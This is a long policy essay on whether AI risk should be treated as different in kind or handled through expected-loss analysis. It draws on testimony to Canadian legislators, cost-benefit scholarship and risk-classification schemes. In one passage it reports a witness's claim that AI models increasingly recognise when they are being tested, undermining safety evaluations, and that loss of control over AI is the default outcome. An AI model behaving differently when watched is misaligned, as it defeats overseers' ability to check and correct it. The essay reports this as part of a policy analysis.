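# Whether Classing AI Risk as Different in Kind Changes Policy Beyond What Expected Harm Implies

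## What is in dispute when AI risk is called different in kind

Governments manage the dangers of most technologies with familiar methods. They certify aircraft, make manufacturers pay for injuries their products cause, and require drug companies to test medicines before selling them and watch for side effects afterwards. Some people who study artificial intelligence think these methods cannot handle its gravest dangers, because AI risk differs in kind from the risks of cars, drugs or the Internet. Others answer that every risk has a probability, a severity and a degree to which effort can reduce it, and that calling a risk different in kind adds nothing once these are known.

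Malo Bourgon put the first view to Canadian legislators on 26 November 2025. He is chief executive officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 that works on making powerful AI systems safe. He testified before the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics, which was studying how Canada should regulate AI. The official transcript is the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). A committee member, identified in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* as the Conservative Gabriel Hardy, recalled that scientists had once said a person travelling by car at 100 km an hour would die, and that many people had expected the Internet to end work. He asked Bourgon what was so different now.

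Bourgon told the committee that a system able to do the general thinking people do "is different in kind. It should be treated as different in kind." An ordinary machine takes over one task, and people then decide what to automate next and work out how. A system that could think generally could take over that work as well. Bourgon granted that many who had warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but he said some were right, citing nuclear weapons, which turned out to be real and which governments treat very differently from the Internet.

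He wanted to stop only the race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task. Self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery could stay, and he thought governments should regulate many current systems as they regulate most new technologies. Two years earlier he had told a forum of US senators much the same, saying that the "playbook" of the last fifty years would be inadequate. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, asked for an office with power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced AI chips, stronger enforcement of export controls, and a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

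Licences, registries and export controls are old tools, though, and the same statement also recommends clearer liability for damage and compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities. So even for Bourgon, "different in kind" means grouping AI with nuclear weapons instead of with the Internet, and applying the stricter tools that go with that group. It does not require legislators to invent new tools.

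His two sentences also make two claims, one about what advanced AI is and one about how to treat it, and the second needs a separate reason. For example, a chemist would class a mineral poison and a bacterial toxin as different in kind, but a food regulator may still limit both with one rule about dose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents the rival thesis, likewise offers "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

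### The reply that the label adds nothing

The other witness that afternoon, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, advised legislators to look for gaps in existing law before writing new law. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors had given American standard-setters similar advice in 2021. They proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of other technology, according to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). The presumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims otherwise, though the three accepted that AI would bring some new problems. For instance, security teams normally list and patch the flaws in a program, but the weakness of a machine-learning model can lie in how it learned its task.

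The full reply goes further and holds that only probability, severity and tractability matter, and that a category is at best a short way of reporting them. This position can still support drastic policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a benevolent planner would spend to avoid an AI catastrophe, using only probabilities, losses and costs. Even at a probability of about 1 percent, which the paper associates with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting such scenarios, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of the world's consumption every year. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but the calculation never requires classing AI as special. Surveys can also compare risks without that label. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, from everyday harms to catastrophes, on the same scales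 of probability and severity.

Bourgon's own testimony is weak evidence that the label is needed. He told the committee that if the race continues with anything like today's techniques, the default outcome is that people lose control of AI, with human extinction the likely result. That is a high probability of the largest possible loss, which would be reason enough for a legislator who believed him to want the race stopped. Calling the risk different in kind would do little to persuade a legislator who didn't.

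The label may have its effect earlier, when people estimate the probability. Hardy's question implied that because fears about cars and the Internet came to little, fears about AI will too. That argument depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a new one. Calling AI different in kind means rejecting cars and the Internet as the right cases. The blog post *AI is Both* proposes another precedent, the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among the other species, which went badly for many of them.

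AgentMa (2026), in the forum post *But AI is Different*, objects that calling AI different is "self-sealing": whatever precedent a sceptic brings, the believer imagines a system capable enough to break the comparison, so no observation can count against the premise. A commenter, Vivek S, replied that the history of electricity or the telephone cannot show whether AI will automate all cognitive labour, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. That seems right, but a clearer mechanism is a reason to assign a higher probability, and probability is already part of the expected-harm calculation that the label was supposed to go beyond. If calling AI "different in kind" only means choosing another reference class, the two sides disagree about probability.

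### The terms

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a river town faces each year a 1-in-100 chance of a flood costing $50 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of one costing $2 billion. The first contributes $0.5 million and the second $2 million, so the expected harm is $2.5 million a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the influential Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which examined nuclear power, introduced the use of "risk" to mean expected harm into risk analysis, and this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

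Two risks differ in degree if they differ only in the amount of some quantity, such as probability or severity. Food regulators have traditionally set the highest permitted dose of a substance at one hundredth of the highest dose that had no observable effect on laboratory animals. If one additive is a thousand times as potent as another, its limit will be a thousand times lower, but regulators use the same method to set both limits.

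Calling a risk different in kind puts it in a separate category, where methods that work for ordinary risks are said not to apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), puts threats to humanity's survival in such a category. He points out that people learned to live with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, and Bostrom claims that such risks make "ordinary risk management ineffective". But he defines his "qualitatively distinct" types of risk by dividing two scales, how many people a risk threatens and how badly it would affect each of them, so the category rests on differences in degree. The category can still be meaningful, because a method can work well up to some point on a scale and fail completely beyond it. Anyone who uses the category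 should explain what fails at that point.

A governance tool is a way to reduce a risk through rules or institutions. The Potomac Institute's *Assessing the Risks of AI* gives compulsory seat belts and airworthiness certification for aircraft as examples from transport. Other tools include liability, incident reporting, licensing and outright bans.

Tractability is how far a given effort would reduce a risk. Asteroids are a good example because the probability and severity of an impact barely change over time. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in half a million years. In 1900 nobody could have done anything about one. By 2002 he thought people who saw one coming in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear-armed rocket. The expected harm before any such effort was about the same in both years, but the case for paying astronomers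 to search the sky existed only in the second.

### Two risks with the same expected harm

Two imaginary risks each have an expected harm of $10 million a year, found by multiplying likelihood by cost. Risk A occurs once a year on average and costs $10 million each time. Risk B has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any year and would cost $10 trillion.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
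| Frequency | once a year on average | one chance in a million each year |
| Cost of one strike | $10 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Likely record after a century | about 100 strikes, about $1 billion in losses | no strike (9,999 chances in 10,000) |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the experts' ratings, gives damage of more than $100 billion as one example of catastrophic harm. A single occurrence of Risk B would cause a hundred times that much damage.

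Risk A is like a city's traffic accidents. Insurers can price it, and a regulator who changes a rule can see within a few years whether losses fell. Risk B is like an asteroid strike, whose probability has to be estimated from theory or distant analogies. A regulator who halved that probability would see no change in losses.

We can test any governance tool by comparing two risks with equal expected harm. If the two risks deserve different policies, expected harm alone does not determine policy. The remaining question is whether the policies should differ because the risks are different in kind, or only because of other quantities that the expected-harm figure leaves out.

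In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick (1981) gave the second answer long before anyone asked the question about AI. They object that "probability times consequence" equates a rare, huge harm with a frequent, small one, which is "clearly not the same thing at all". They instead draw a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much, and they hold that the risk is the whole curve, not its mean. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

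The curves for A and B differ sharply. If A's strikes are independent of one another, the chance that a year's losses reach $10 million is about 63 percent. The chance is about 26 percent for $20 million and about one in nine million for $100 million, which would take ten strikes in one year. For B, the chance is one in a million for every amount up to $10 trillion. A is therefore the more likely source of a yearly loss below about $100 million, and B is the more likely source above that. Anyone with a reason to care about very large losses in particular can see from the curves which risk is more likely to cause them, without sorting the two risks into kinds.

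Tractability can also distinguish A from B. Suppose that $1 million a year would halve the frequency of A but lower the probability of B by only 1 percent. The money would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year if spent on A, but only $100,000 if spent on B. Other made-up figures could favor spending on B.

Classing a risk as different in kind matters in itself only if two risks with the same curve, the same response to every policy tool and equally good evidence behind the estimates would still deserve different policies because of their class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible example from outside technology. One person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws a brick without checking whether anyone is there. According to the encyclopedia, it is not obvious that a calculation of probabilities can express the moral difference between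 them. Someone who thinks quantities suffice may reply that "harm by intention" can be counted as a worse outcome and weighted accordingly. But if anything can count as a quantity, the claim that quantities suffice becomes as unfalsifiable as the premise AgentMa attacks. A fair version of the claim includes only quantities that an analyst could estimate, at least roughly, before knowing which policy they will favour.

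### What a classification might change

The claim that AI risk should be treated as different in kind can mean that legislators should decide by a different rule, that they should use different policy tools, or that the law should impose different duties. People who agree about one of these can disagree about the others.

A decision rule turns estimates into a choice, and the usual rule is to pick the option with the least expected harm, counting the option's cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty do. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the usual rule favors the second. Many cautious people would pick the first to avoid the larger disaster, even though it doubles the expected deaths. Economists and philosophers have built rules that allow this, for example by replacing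 probabilities with other weights. But such a rule can apply to every risk, including traffic accidents, in which case it needs no categories of risk. A classification changes the decision rule only if it puts some risks under a different rule from the rest, which Bourgon did not ask for.

His complaint about the old playbook is mostly about its tools. He told the Canadian committee that liability was useful on the way to superintelligence but would not remove the incentive to race for it, and that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which threatens the validity of safety tests. These are factual claims about particular tools, and their truth doesn't depend on how anyone classifies AI risk. A court can make a firm pay for Risk A, but no firm could pay for Risk B because the damages would be too large. Here "different in kind" would summarise many separate findings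 about tractability, and how well it did so would depend on whether the tools do fail together.

Categories affect legal duties because statutes assign duties by category. Many countries require makers of medicines to keep monitoring their products after they go on sale. The duty applies because the product is a medicine, even if its expected harm is low. Legislators can have good reason to write law this way even if expected harm alone determines how serious a risk is, because an inspector can check whether a product is a medicine far more easily than estimate the harm it will do.

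The drawback is that somebody has to define the category, and Guilmain pressed this point hardest. He told the committee that he could not define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on a technology that nobody could define. He said Canadian lawyers were still arguing over what counted as a "high-impact" AI system. He also worried about defining the category too broadly. By his reading of the European Union's AI Act, the owner of a CrossFit gym in a Quebec village who wanted software to comment on members' movements would need compliance assessments, written policies, human oversight and possibly a register of incidents.

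## The case that probability, severity and tractability are enough

A legislator who distrusts categories can try to decide by numbers instead. Some proponents of this approach would have governments rank risks by probability times severity, and others would add a score for tractability. The strongest proposal is to compare policies rather than rank risks, and it is the only one of the three that makes the label "different in kind" redundant.

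### Probability times severity

Multiplying probability by severity keeps rare disasters from being overlooked. The American judge Richard Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gave the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a wave comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, which a government can compare with yearly road deaths. The period chosen affects how large a risk seems. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an official estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33 percent chance each year of the kind of flood it suffered in 2005, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years. Anyone weighing the cost of a levee should compare it with the risk over the same period.

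Probability times severity is $10 million a year for both Risk A and Risk B, so a government that used only this figure would give them equal priority. It would know that no policy against either risk is worth more than $10 million a year, but not whether any policy is worth having, because the figure doesn't measure what policies achieve.

Posner needed that information to judge different responses to the same 2,500 tsunami deaths a year. He thought that sirens, public education and better emergency services would probably cost less than the losses they prevented. Moving people away from the coast would save even more lives, but he expected the costs to exceed the benefits except in the most vulnerable or least valuable areas.

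### A single score for tractability

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, wants to know how much good one more person or dollar would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides this into scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that they would solve by doubling the effort, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into it now. Multiplied together, these give the answer:

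good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share solved ÷ proportional rise in effort) × (proportional rise in effort ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours uses solvability as its measure of tractability, and it can overturn a ranking based on size. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to slow, which is a strong reason against working on it now. To keep the arithmetic simple, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much. A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, and 6 if doubling the effort would solve a tenth.

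A risk's tractability depends on the tool used to reduce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can respond to Risk A or Risk B with either liability or licensing, and that each tool costs $2 million a year. The government already spends $2 million a year on each risk, so either tool doubles spending on that risk. Liability cuts Risk A by 60 percent but Risk B by only 0.5 percent, because Risk B is a $10 trillion disaster that no firm could pay for, so the threat of damages deters little. Licensing cuts each risk by 30 percent.

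An analyst thinking of liability will score A's solvability at about 7.6 and B's at about 3.4. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the total scores differ by 4 or more, so A looks like clearly the better problem to work on. An analyst thinking of licensing will give both risks about 7.0 and rank them equally. The government can't determine which tool to use from either set of scores.

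80,000 Hours scores whole problems, which is too coarse for a legislator who has already decided to do something about AI and is choosing between tools. This is not a serious flaw in a framework for choosing a career. 80,000 Hours made the scores for problems where nobody has good data on specific interventions, as in political advocacy or original research, and says that people should compare interventions directly where such data exist.

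### Comparing policies by expected loss

Expected loss under a policy is the harm still expected once the policy is in force, plus what the policy costs. For a policy x and possible outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, the formula is:

expected loss under x = p₁(x) × L₁ + p₂(x) × L₂ + p₃(x) × L₃ + … + C(x)

Here p₁(x) is the probability of outcome 1 under policy x, L₁ is the loss if that outcome happens, and C(x) is the cost of the policy, including benefits people give up because of it. Doing nothing counts as a policy too. Some tools, such as evacuation plans, limit damage without preventing accidents. In the formula, they shift probability from a worse outcome to a milder one. The government should pick the policy with the lowest total.

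| Policy | Expected loss from Risk A, per year | Expected loss from Risk B, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Liability | $4 million + $2 million = $6 million | $9.95 million + $2 million = $11.95 million |
| Licensing | $7 million + $2 million = $9 million | $7 million + $2 million = $9 million |

Liability is the better tool for A, with a net gain of $4 million a year compared with $1 million for licensing. Licensing is better for B, where it gains $1 million and liability loses $1.95 million. So the two risks call for different tools even though their expected harm is the same, and policymakers can work this out without classing the risks as different in kind.

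If each tool still removes its usual share of the harm the other leaves, using both on A gives an expected loss of $6.8 million, which is worse than with liability alone. Liability leaves $4 million of harm a year, and adding licensing would cost $2 million and remove only $1.2 million of that. Using both on B would be worse than doing nothing.

Suppose a witness tells the government that B is different in kind. If the witness means that no court could collect $10 trillion in damages, the 0.5 percent already reflects that. If the witness means that B would destroy things nobody could rebuild, $10 trillion may be too low. The witness may instead mean that the one-in-a-million estimate relies on the wrong precedents, or that licensing would stop firms from making useful products and so cost more than $2 million. These last three objections could change the answer, but only by changing a number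 in the formula. A witness who accepts every number and still wants special treatment for B is asking the government to choose a policy with a higher expected loss.

If any two risks have the same probabilities, losses and costs under every available policy, they also have the same expected loss under each policy, so the best policy for one is the best for the other. Labeling one of them "different in kind" can change the best policy only by changing a probability, a loss, a tool's effect or a cost.

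Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, is a good test because he believes extinction is different in kind and still calculates the loss. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he says human extinction "differs in kind from even very large temporary welfare losses". His formula adds up people's welfare over all future dates, discounts the later ones, and multiplies each by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. An ordinary disaster therefore appears as a fall in welfare followed by a recovery, while extinction makes every later entry zero.

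This treats the difference in kind as a larger loss. If welfare would otherwise stay constant and the discount rate is 3 percent a year, the whole future is worth about 33 years of present welfare. A disaster that halved welfare for ten years would destroy about 4.3 years' worth, so extinction would be roughly eight times as bad. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it would be about 21 times as bad. Leigh thinks the 3 to 5 percent rates that economists commonly use are too high for human lives, since at 5 percent one life today would count for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. This is a serious dispute about the size of the loss, and Leigh still uses cost–benefit analysis to handle it.

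### From Posner to Arkoudas

Lawyers were applying this method to catastrophes well before most legislators had heard of AI risk. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004), which assessed asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism in a single cost–benefit framework but arrived at different remedies for them. A hostile review in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, criticizes Posner for wanting more money for NASA to defend against asteroids and a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of each dangerous physics project. It notes that he also worried about "superintelligent robots".

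Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. By that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be worth at least $600 million a year. According to the Center for Effective Government, an American watchdog group, he conceded that this method has trouble with unknowable probabilities and incalculable benefits.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a government has to compare policies and cannot simply guard against whatever it fears. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids every option and "leads in no direction at all". An expected-loss calculation can compare the options because it counts the probability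 and size of the losses from both a ban and the absence of one.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, extends this to AI. If certain uses of AI would do $500 million of harm and bring benefits worth somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, banning them would be a mistake even if nobody could say where in that range the benefits would fall. Sunstein allows for a rule that avoids the worst case when probabilities are truly unknown, but ignorance of the probabilities is the reason for that rule, so it could apply just as well early in a pandemic.

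In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that American agencies should use cost–benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. He considers a compromise in which agencies take special precautions only against threats above some threshold of plausibility, but replies that the threshold would have to differ from risk to risk. A 0.01 percent chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable while a 0.001 percent chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. An agency would need numbers to set each threshold, and once it had them it might as well do the full cost–benefit analysis. The same objection applies to a special class for AI if officials would have to estimate probabilities and losses to decide what belongs in it.

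In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024), Konstantine Arkoudas rejects what he calls an "exceptionalism argument" for regulating AI more strictly than other software. Its premises are that AI has broad and novel capabilities, can learn, relies on historical data and advances quickly. Arkoudas disputes some of these premises, but his main reply is that even if AI's capabilities were unique, "it simply does not follow" that governments should regulate AI more heavily.

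He compares AI with blockchain, which was also new and had many uses. Friends who use a blockchain to track the books they lend each other don't need a regulator. Money laundering with cryptocurrency does need regulating, but criminals also use cash for this, and governments dealt with that without banning cash. He thinks rules should start from a particular harm, as American rules for software already do. The nuclear regulator oversees the code that runs reactors, and other agencies oversee the code in aircraft and medical devices.

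Before any new rule is adopted, Arkoudas would ask what harm it is supposed to prevent, in what context, at what cost and with what side effects. These questions cover nearly the same terms as the expected-loss formula. The cost can be decisive, and he cites a 2020 article that found banks and others spend over a hundred times as much complying with money-laundering rules as the authorities recover from criminals.

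Arkoudas is right that "AI is unique" no more implies heavier rules than lighter ones. He is less convincing when he argues from the fact that ordinary software errors have done far more harm than AI, because a risk like B can go a century without causing any harm. His preference for regulating sector by sector also works best when a harm belongs to a sector. If a general-purpose system escaped its developers' control, it is not obvious that the aviation or medical regulator should have prevented it.

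### Choosing the reference class first

Arkoudas also supports his case with a list of old panics. In 1819 a German newspaper objected to street lighting because God had decreed darkness after light. Some people thought rail passengers' bodies would melt at 50 miles an hour, and others were afraid to stand near a telephone in a thunderstorm. He concludes that fears about new technology often turn out wildly exaggerated. But this list is itself a reference class, and he has filled it with false alarms and left out nuclear weapons, the precedent Bourgon gave the Canadian committee.

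Sunstein similarly worries that someone might expect AI to do no horrific harm because earlier innovations did none. He quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that people cope with an unknown future partly by assuming that the present is a good guide to it, and who thought such techniques were "liable to collapse".

All this supports the best reply to the expected-loss argument. If "different in kind" is a claim about which past cases AI resembles, an analyst has to settle that claim before estimating Risk B's probability at one in a million, so showing that the label is redundant once the numbers are in place doesn't show that the analyst could have done without it.

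Every estimate depends to some extent on a reference class. The Australian Treasury lecture puts the chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300 a year, but an insurer covering a thatched cottage has to decide whether to compare it with all houses or only with thatched ones. The insurer has long records for both. AI disasters have almost no record, so the choice of class can determine nearly the whole estimate.

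In Phillips-Robins's account, an analyst begins with a general expectation about a kind of action, such as regulating research, and a specific estimate should move that expectation less the more uncertain it is. Suppose earlier rules of one kind brought average benefits of $1 million, give or take $1 million, and a new study puts the benefit of an AI rule at $100 million, give or take $10 million. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its margin of error, so the study counts for a hundredth as much as the earlier rules, and the combined estimate is about $2 million. If the analyst had begun with a class of rules that brought $50 million on average, with the same $1 million margin, the combined estimate would have been about $50 million.

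So the choice of class can matter more than any other step, and people who dismiss the label as rhetoric miss this. But that doesn't mean the label should also affect the decision once the estimates are made. If two analysts start with different classes but reach the same probabilities, losses, tool effects and costs, they should choose the same policy.

It may not be possible to choose the class on evidence. AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing", which is really an objection to this choice, and lists three ways in which believers protect it: they place superintelligence outside every sample of past cases, assume that enough intelligence would get around any obstacle, and describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. For example, a sceptic may argue that societies could control AI because they have controlled coerced populations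 for thousands of years. The believer answers that slaves had human goals and limited power.

Such answers may be true. AgentMa thinks this way of arguing explains why well-informed people who share the same facts give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 1 percent and 50 percent. Moving from the first to the second would require evidence 99 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not.

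Expert estimates of the risk do differ widely. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey had three differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, and 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave more than 10 percent, so part of the variation comes from the wording. People may also differ about how soon advanced AI will arrive or how well governments will respond. AgentMa offers no data to separate these causes from the premise that AI is different, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

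The premise that AI risk is different in kind can be tested if its believers say which systems it covers. If they say, for example, that AI will become different once it can do most of the work of building its successor, people can check whether that is happening. AgentMa's May 2026 post made a similarly testable claim that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and gave as a reason that no firm was firing its programmers to buy computing power. Believers and sceptics could both say in advance how far their probabilities would move if events proved this claim wrong. Sceptics need to commit in advance too, because someone determined to class AI with the Internet can find a way to call each new ability ordinary.

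AgentMa also argues that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the Internet added to economic output, even with full records of both, so armchair predictions about a system unlike any before it should be even less reliable. Perhaps so, but this counts against confidence in any estimate, because someone who cannot predict such a system has no better reason to settle on a probability of 1 percent than on 10 percent.

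The commenter Vivek S suggested using different methods for different questions about AI. History is a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. For the probability that powerful AI will take control from people, Vivek saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, and accepted that no method is especially good. This approach is useful because it lets an analyst choose a reference class for each question, such as electricity for the speed of adoption and biological weapons for the severity of misuse.

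But a precedent or mechanism for one entry doesn't carry over to another. Vivek's claim that AI has an unusually clear mechanism was about automating mental work. Arkoudas quotes Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, who said in 2023 that we have some evidence and an idea of the mechanism for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, but neither for superintelligence. Both claims can be true, because knowing how AI could replace workers doesn't by itself explain how it could kill everyone.

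### Spreading belief over several classes

An analyst who can't decide between reference classes could give each a weight. Sunstein mentions the general technique of assigning "probabilities to probabilities" when a single figure can't be determined.

Suppose a $10 trillion AI disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million if AI resembles ordinary technologies, and 1 in 100,000 if it resembles nuclear weapons. These figures are again invented. A legislator who is sure AI belongs in the ordinary class expects $1 million of harm a year and should reject licensing, which would cost $2 million and prevent $0.3 million of harm. A legislator who is sure it belongs in the nuclear class expects $100 million of harm a year and should accept licensing, which would prevent $30 million. A third legislator gives the ordinary class 90 percent and the nuclear class 10 percent. The average probability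 is 1.09 in a million, almost the same as Risk B's, and the expected harm is $10.9 million a year. Licensing would prevent about $3.3 million of that harm, so it is worth the $2 million.

Licensing is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability that AI belongs in the nuclear class above about 6 percent. A legislator who puts it at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent disagree deeply about what AI is, but they should vote the same way on this licence. They only need to decide whether the probability is above that threshold, which they can do without settling the classification.

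Someone still has to choose the weights. Sunstein calls the rule behind equal weights arbitrary, since having no reason to prefer one probability is not a reason to think them equally likely. Equal weights also depend on how someone divides the classes. With two classes, ordinary technologies and nuclear weapons, the nuclear class gets half the weight. If someone splits the ordinary class into cars, electricity and the Internet, the nuclear class gets a quarter, though nobody has learned anything about AI.

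A frightening class can dominate the result even when its weight is small. In the example, the nuclear class has 10 percent of the weight but accounts for 92 percent of the expected harm. A sceptic could fairly object that an advocate might add an even worse class at 1 percent and change the decision again. Phillips-Robins offers a partial safeguard. He would require agencies to make a convincing case in words as well when a result relies heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and he thinks wilder claims should usually get much lower probabilities.

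The choice of reference class also affects how well a policy can be expected to work, so the harm prevented should be calculated within each class before averaging. Suppose licensing would cut the risk by 30 percent if AI resembles ordinary technologies, but by only 5 percent if it resembles nuclear weapons, because governments would then have strong reasons to build it in secret. Licensing would prevent $0.3 million of harm a year in the first case and $5 million in the second. With weights of 90 and 10 percent, the average is $0.77 million, much less than the $2 million cost. Multiplying the average cut of 27.5 percent by the average harm of $10.9 million gives about $3 million, which wrongly makes licensing look worthwhile, because nearly all the harm lies in the class where licensing hardly works.

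An analyst therefore has to calculate each policy's expected loss separately for each class before averaging. Two legislators could agree that the yearly chance of disaster is about one in a million and still have good reason to vote differently on licensing, if only one of them expects the danger to come mostly from situations where licensing would fail.

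## Risk classes that prescribe a strategy, and the arguments from irreversibility and ignorance

An expected-loss calculation applies the same method to every risk and changes only the numbers. Some risk analysts think the method should change too. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, of a technology-assessment academy in Stuttgart, first developed a scheme that varies the method for a German advisory council on global environmental change. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn 1999) sorts risks into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology and gives each class its own strategy. They published a revised version in 2002. Because each class comes with a strategy, the scheme is a useful example of how calling a risk different in kind could guide an official.

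### Nine criteria and six classes

An analyst using the 2002 version rates a risk on nine criteria. Two are the familiar measures of extent of damage and probability. Incertitude is the uncertainty in these estimates, from statistical error to ignorance. Ubiquity is how widely the damage would spread, persistency is how long it would last, and reversibility is whether the earlier state could be restored, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning a river. Delay is the time between the cause and the damage. Violation of equity, which the 1999 version did not list separately, is high when one group enjoys the benefits and another bears the danger. Potential for mobilisation is how strongly a risk offends people's interests or values and so provokes conflict or fear.

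The ratings put a risk in one of three areas. In the normal area, the estimates are fairly certain, the damage is limited in size and spread, and people can repair it. Klinke and Renn's main claim is that multiplying probability by damage is enough only in this area. In the intermediate area, the risk raises serious concern on at least one criterion, and they think multiplying probability by damage leaves out too much to guide a decision. In the intolerable area, the danger outweighs any likely benefit, so officials should stop the activity or reduce the risk until it is no longer intolerable.

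Rating nine criteria as only "high" or "low" would still allow 512 types of risk. Klinke and Renn thought such a list would be useless. Some criteria nearly always go together, and other combinations have few or no real examples. Klinke and Renn kept six classes, each defined by an extreme rating on one or more criteria.

| Class | What is extreme | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very large damage, very low probability | Nuclear power stations, large dams | Risk-based: limit the possible damage, prepare for emergencies |
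| Cyclops | Very large damage, probability unknown | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Risk-based: find out the probability, guard against surprise |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Some genetically modified crops | Precautionary: restrict the activity while research continues |
| Pandora | Damage widespread, lasting and irreversible | Long-lived organic pollutants | Precautionary: contain the source, develop substitutes |
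| Cassandra | Large and likely damage after a long delay | Climate change | Discursive: build awareness and long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Small damage, low probability, great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive: inform people, involve them, earn trust |

A risk-based strategy relies on scientific estimates. A precautionary strategy limits exposure before those estimates are reliable, so that mistakes stay small. A discursive strategy uses public discussion when people ignore a danger or disagree about how much it matters.

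These classes, much like Bostrom's category of existential risk, turn differences in degree into differences in kind. Each strategy targets whichever feature of the risk is extreme. Officials try to reduce the loss from a Damocles risk and to learn the probability of a Cyclops risk. The class is therefore a rough guess about where effort will do the most good, and a busy official may find that more useful than a table of nine ratings.

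But the guess doesn't include a budget. If licensing cost $4 million a year instead of $2 million, the expected loss from Risk B would be $11 million a year with a licence, compared with $10 million for doing nothing. B would still be in the same class, and the advice would still be to reduce the danger.

Violation of equity and potential for mobilisation are the hardest criteria to fit into an expected-loss calculation. Suppose a chemical plant and a hospital's X-ray machines do the same expected harm. The hospital's patients benefit from the X-rays, but the plant's neighbours get none of its profits. An economist can give the neighbours' losses extra weight, but measuring the plant won't determine the right weight, and public discussion is a reasonable way to choose it. This is a good argument for discursive strategies, but it applies wherever people dispute the weights, including to small,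 well-understood risks in the normal area.

### Placing Risk A, Risk B and loss of control over AI

Klinke and Renn did not rate any of these three risks, so the placements here are an interpretation of their criteria.

Risk A belongs in the normal area if its $10 million losses stay local and people can repair them. Risk B, with enormous damage and a one-in-a-million probability, is a Damocles risk if there is good evidence for that probability. If the figure came from a loose analogy, B would move to the Cyclops class, and the advice would shift from limiting the damage to finding out the probability. Expected harm would be $10 million a year either way. So the scheme takes account of the quality of the evidence, which the expected-harm figure leaves out.

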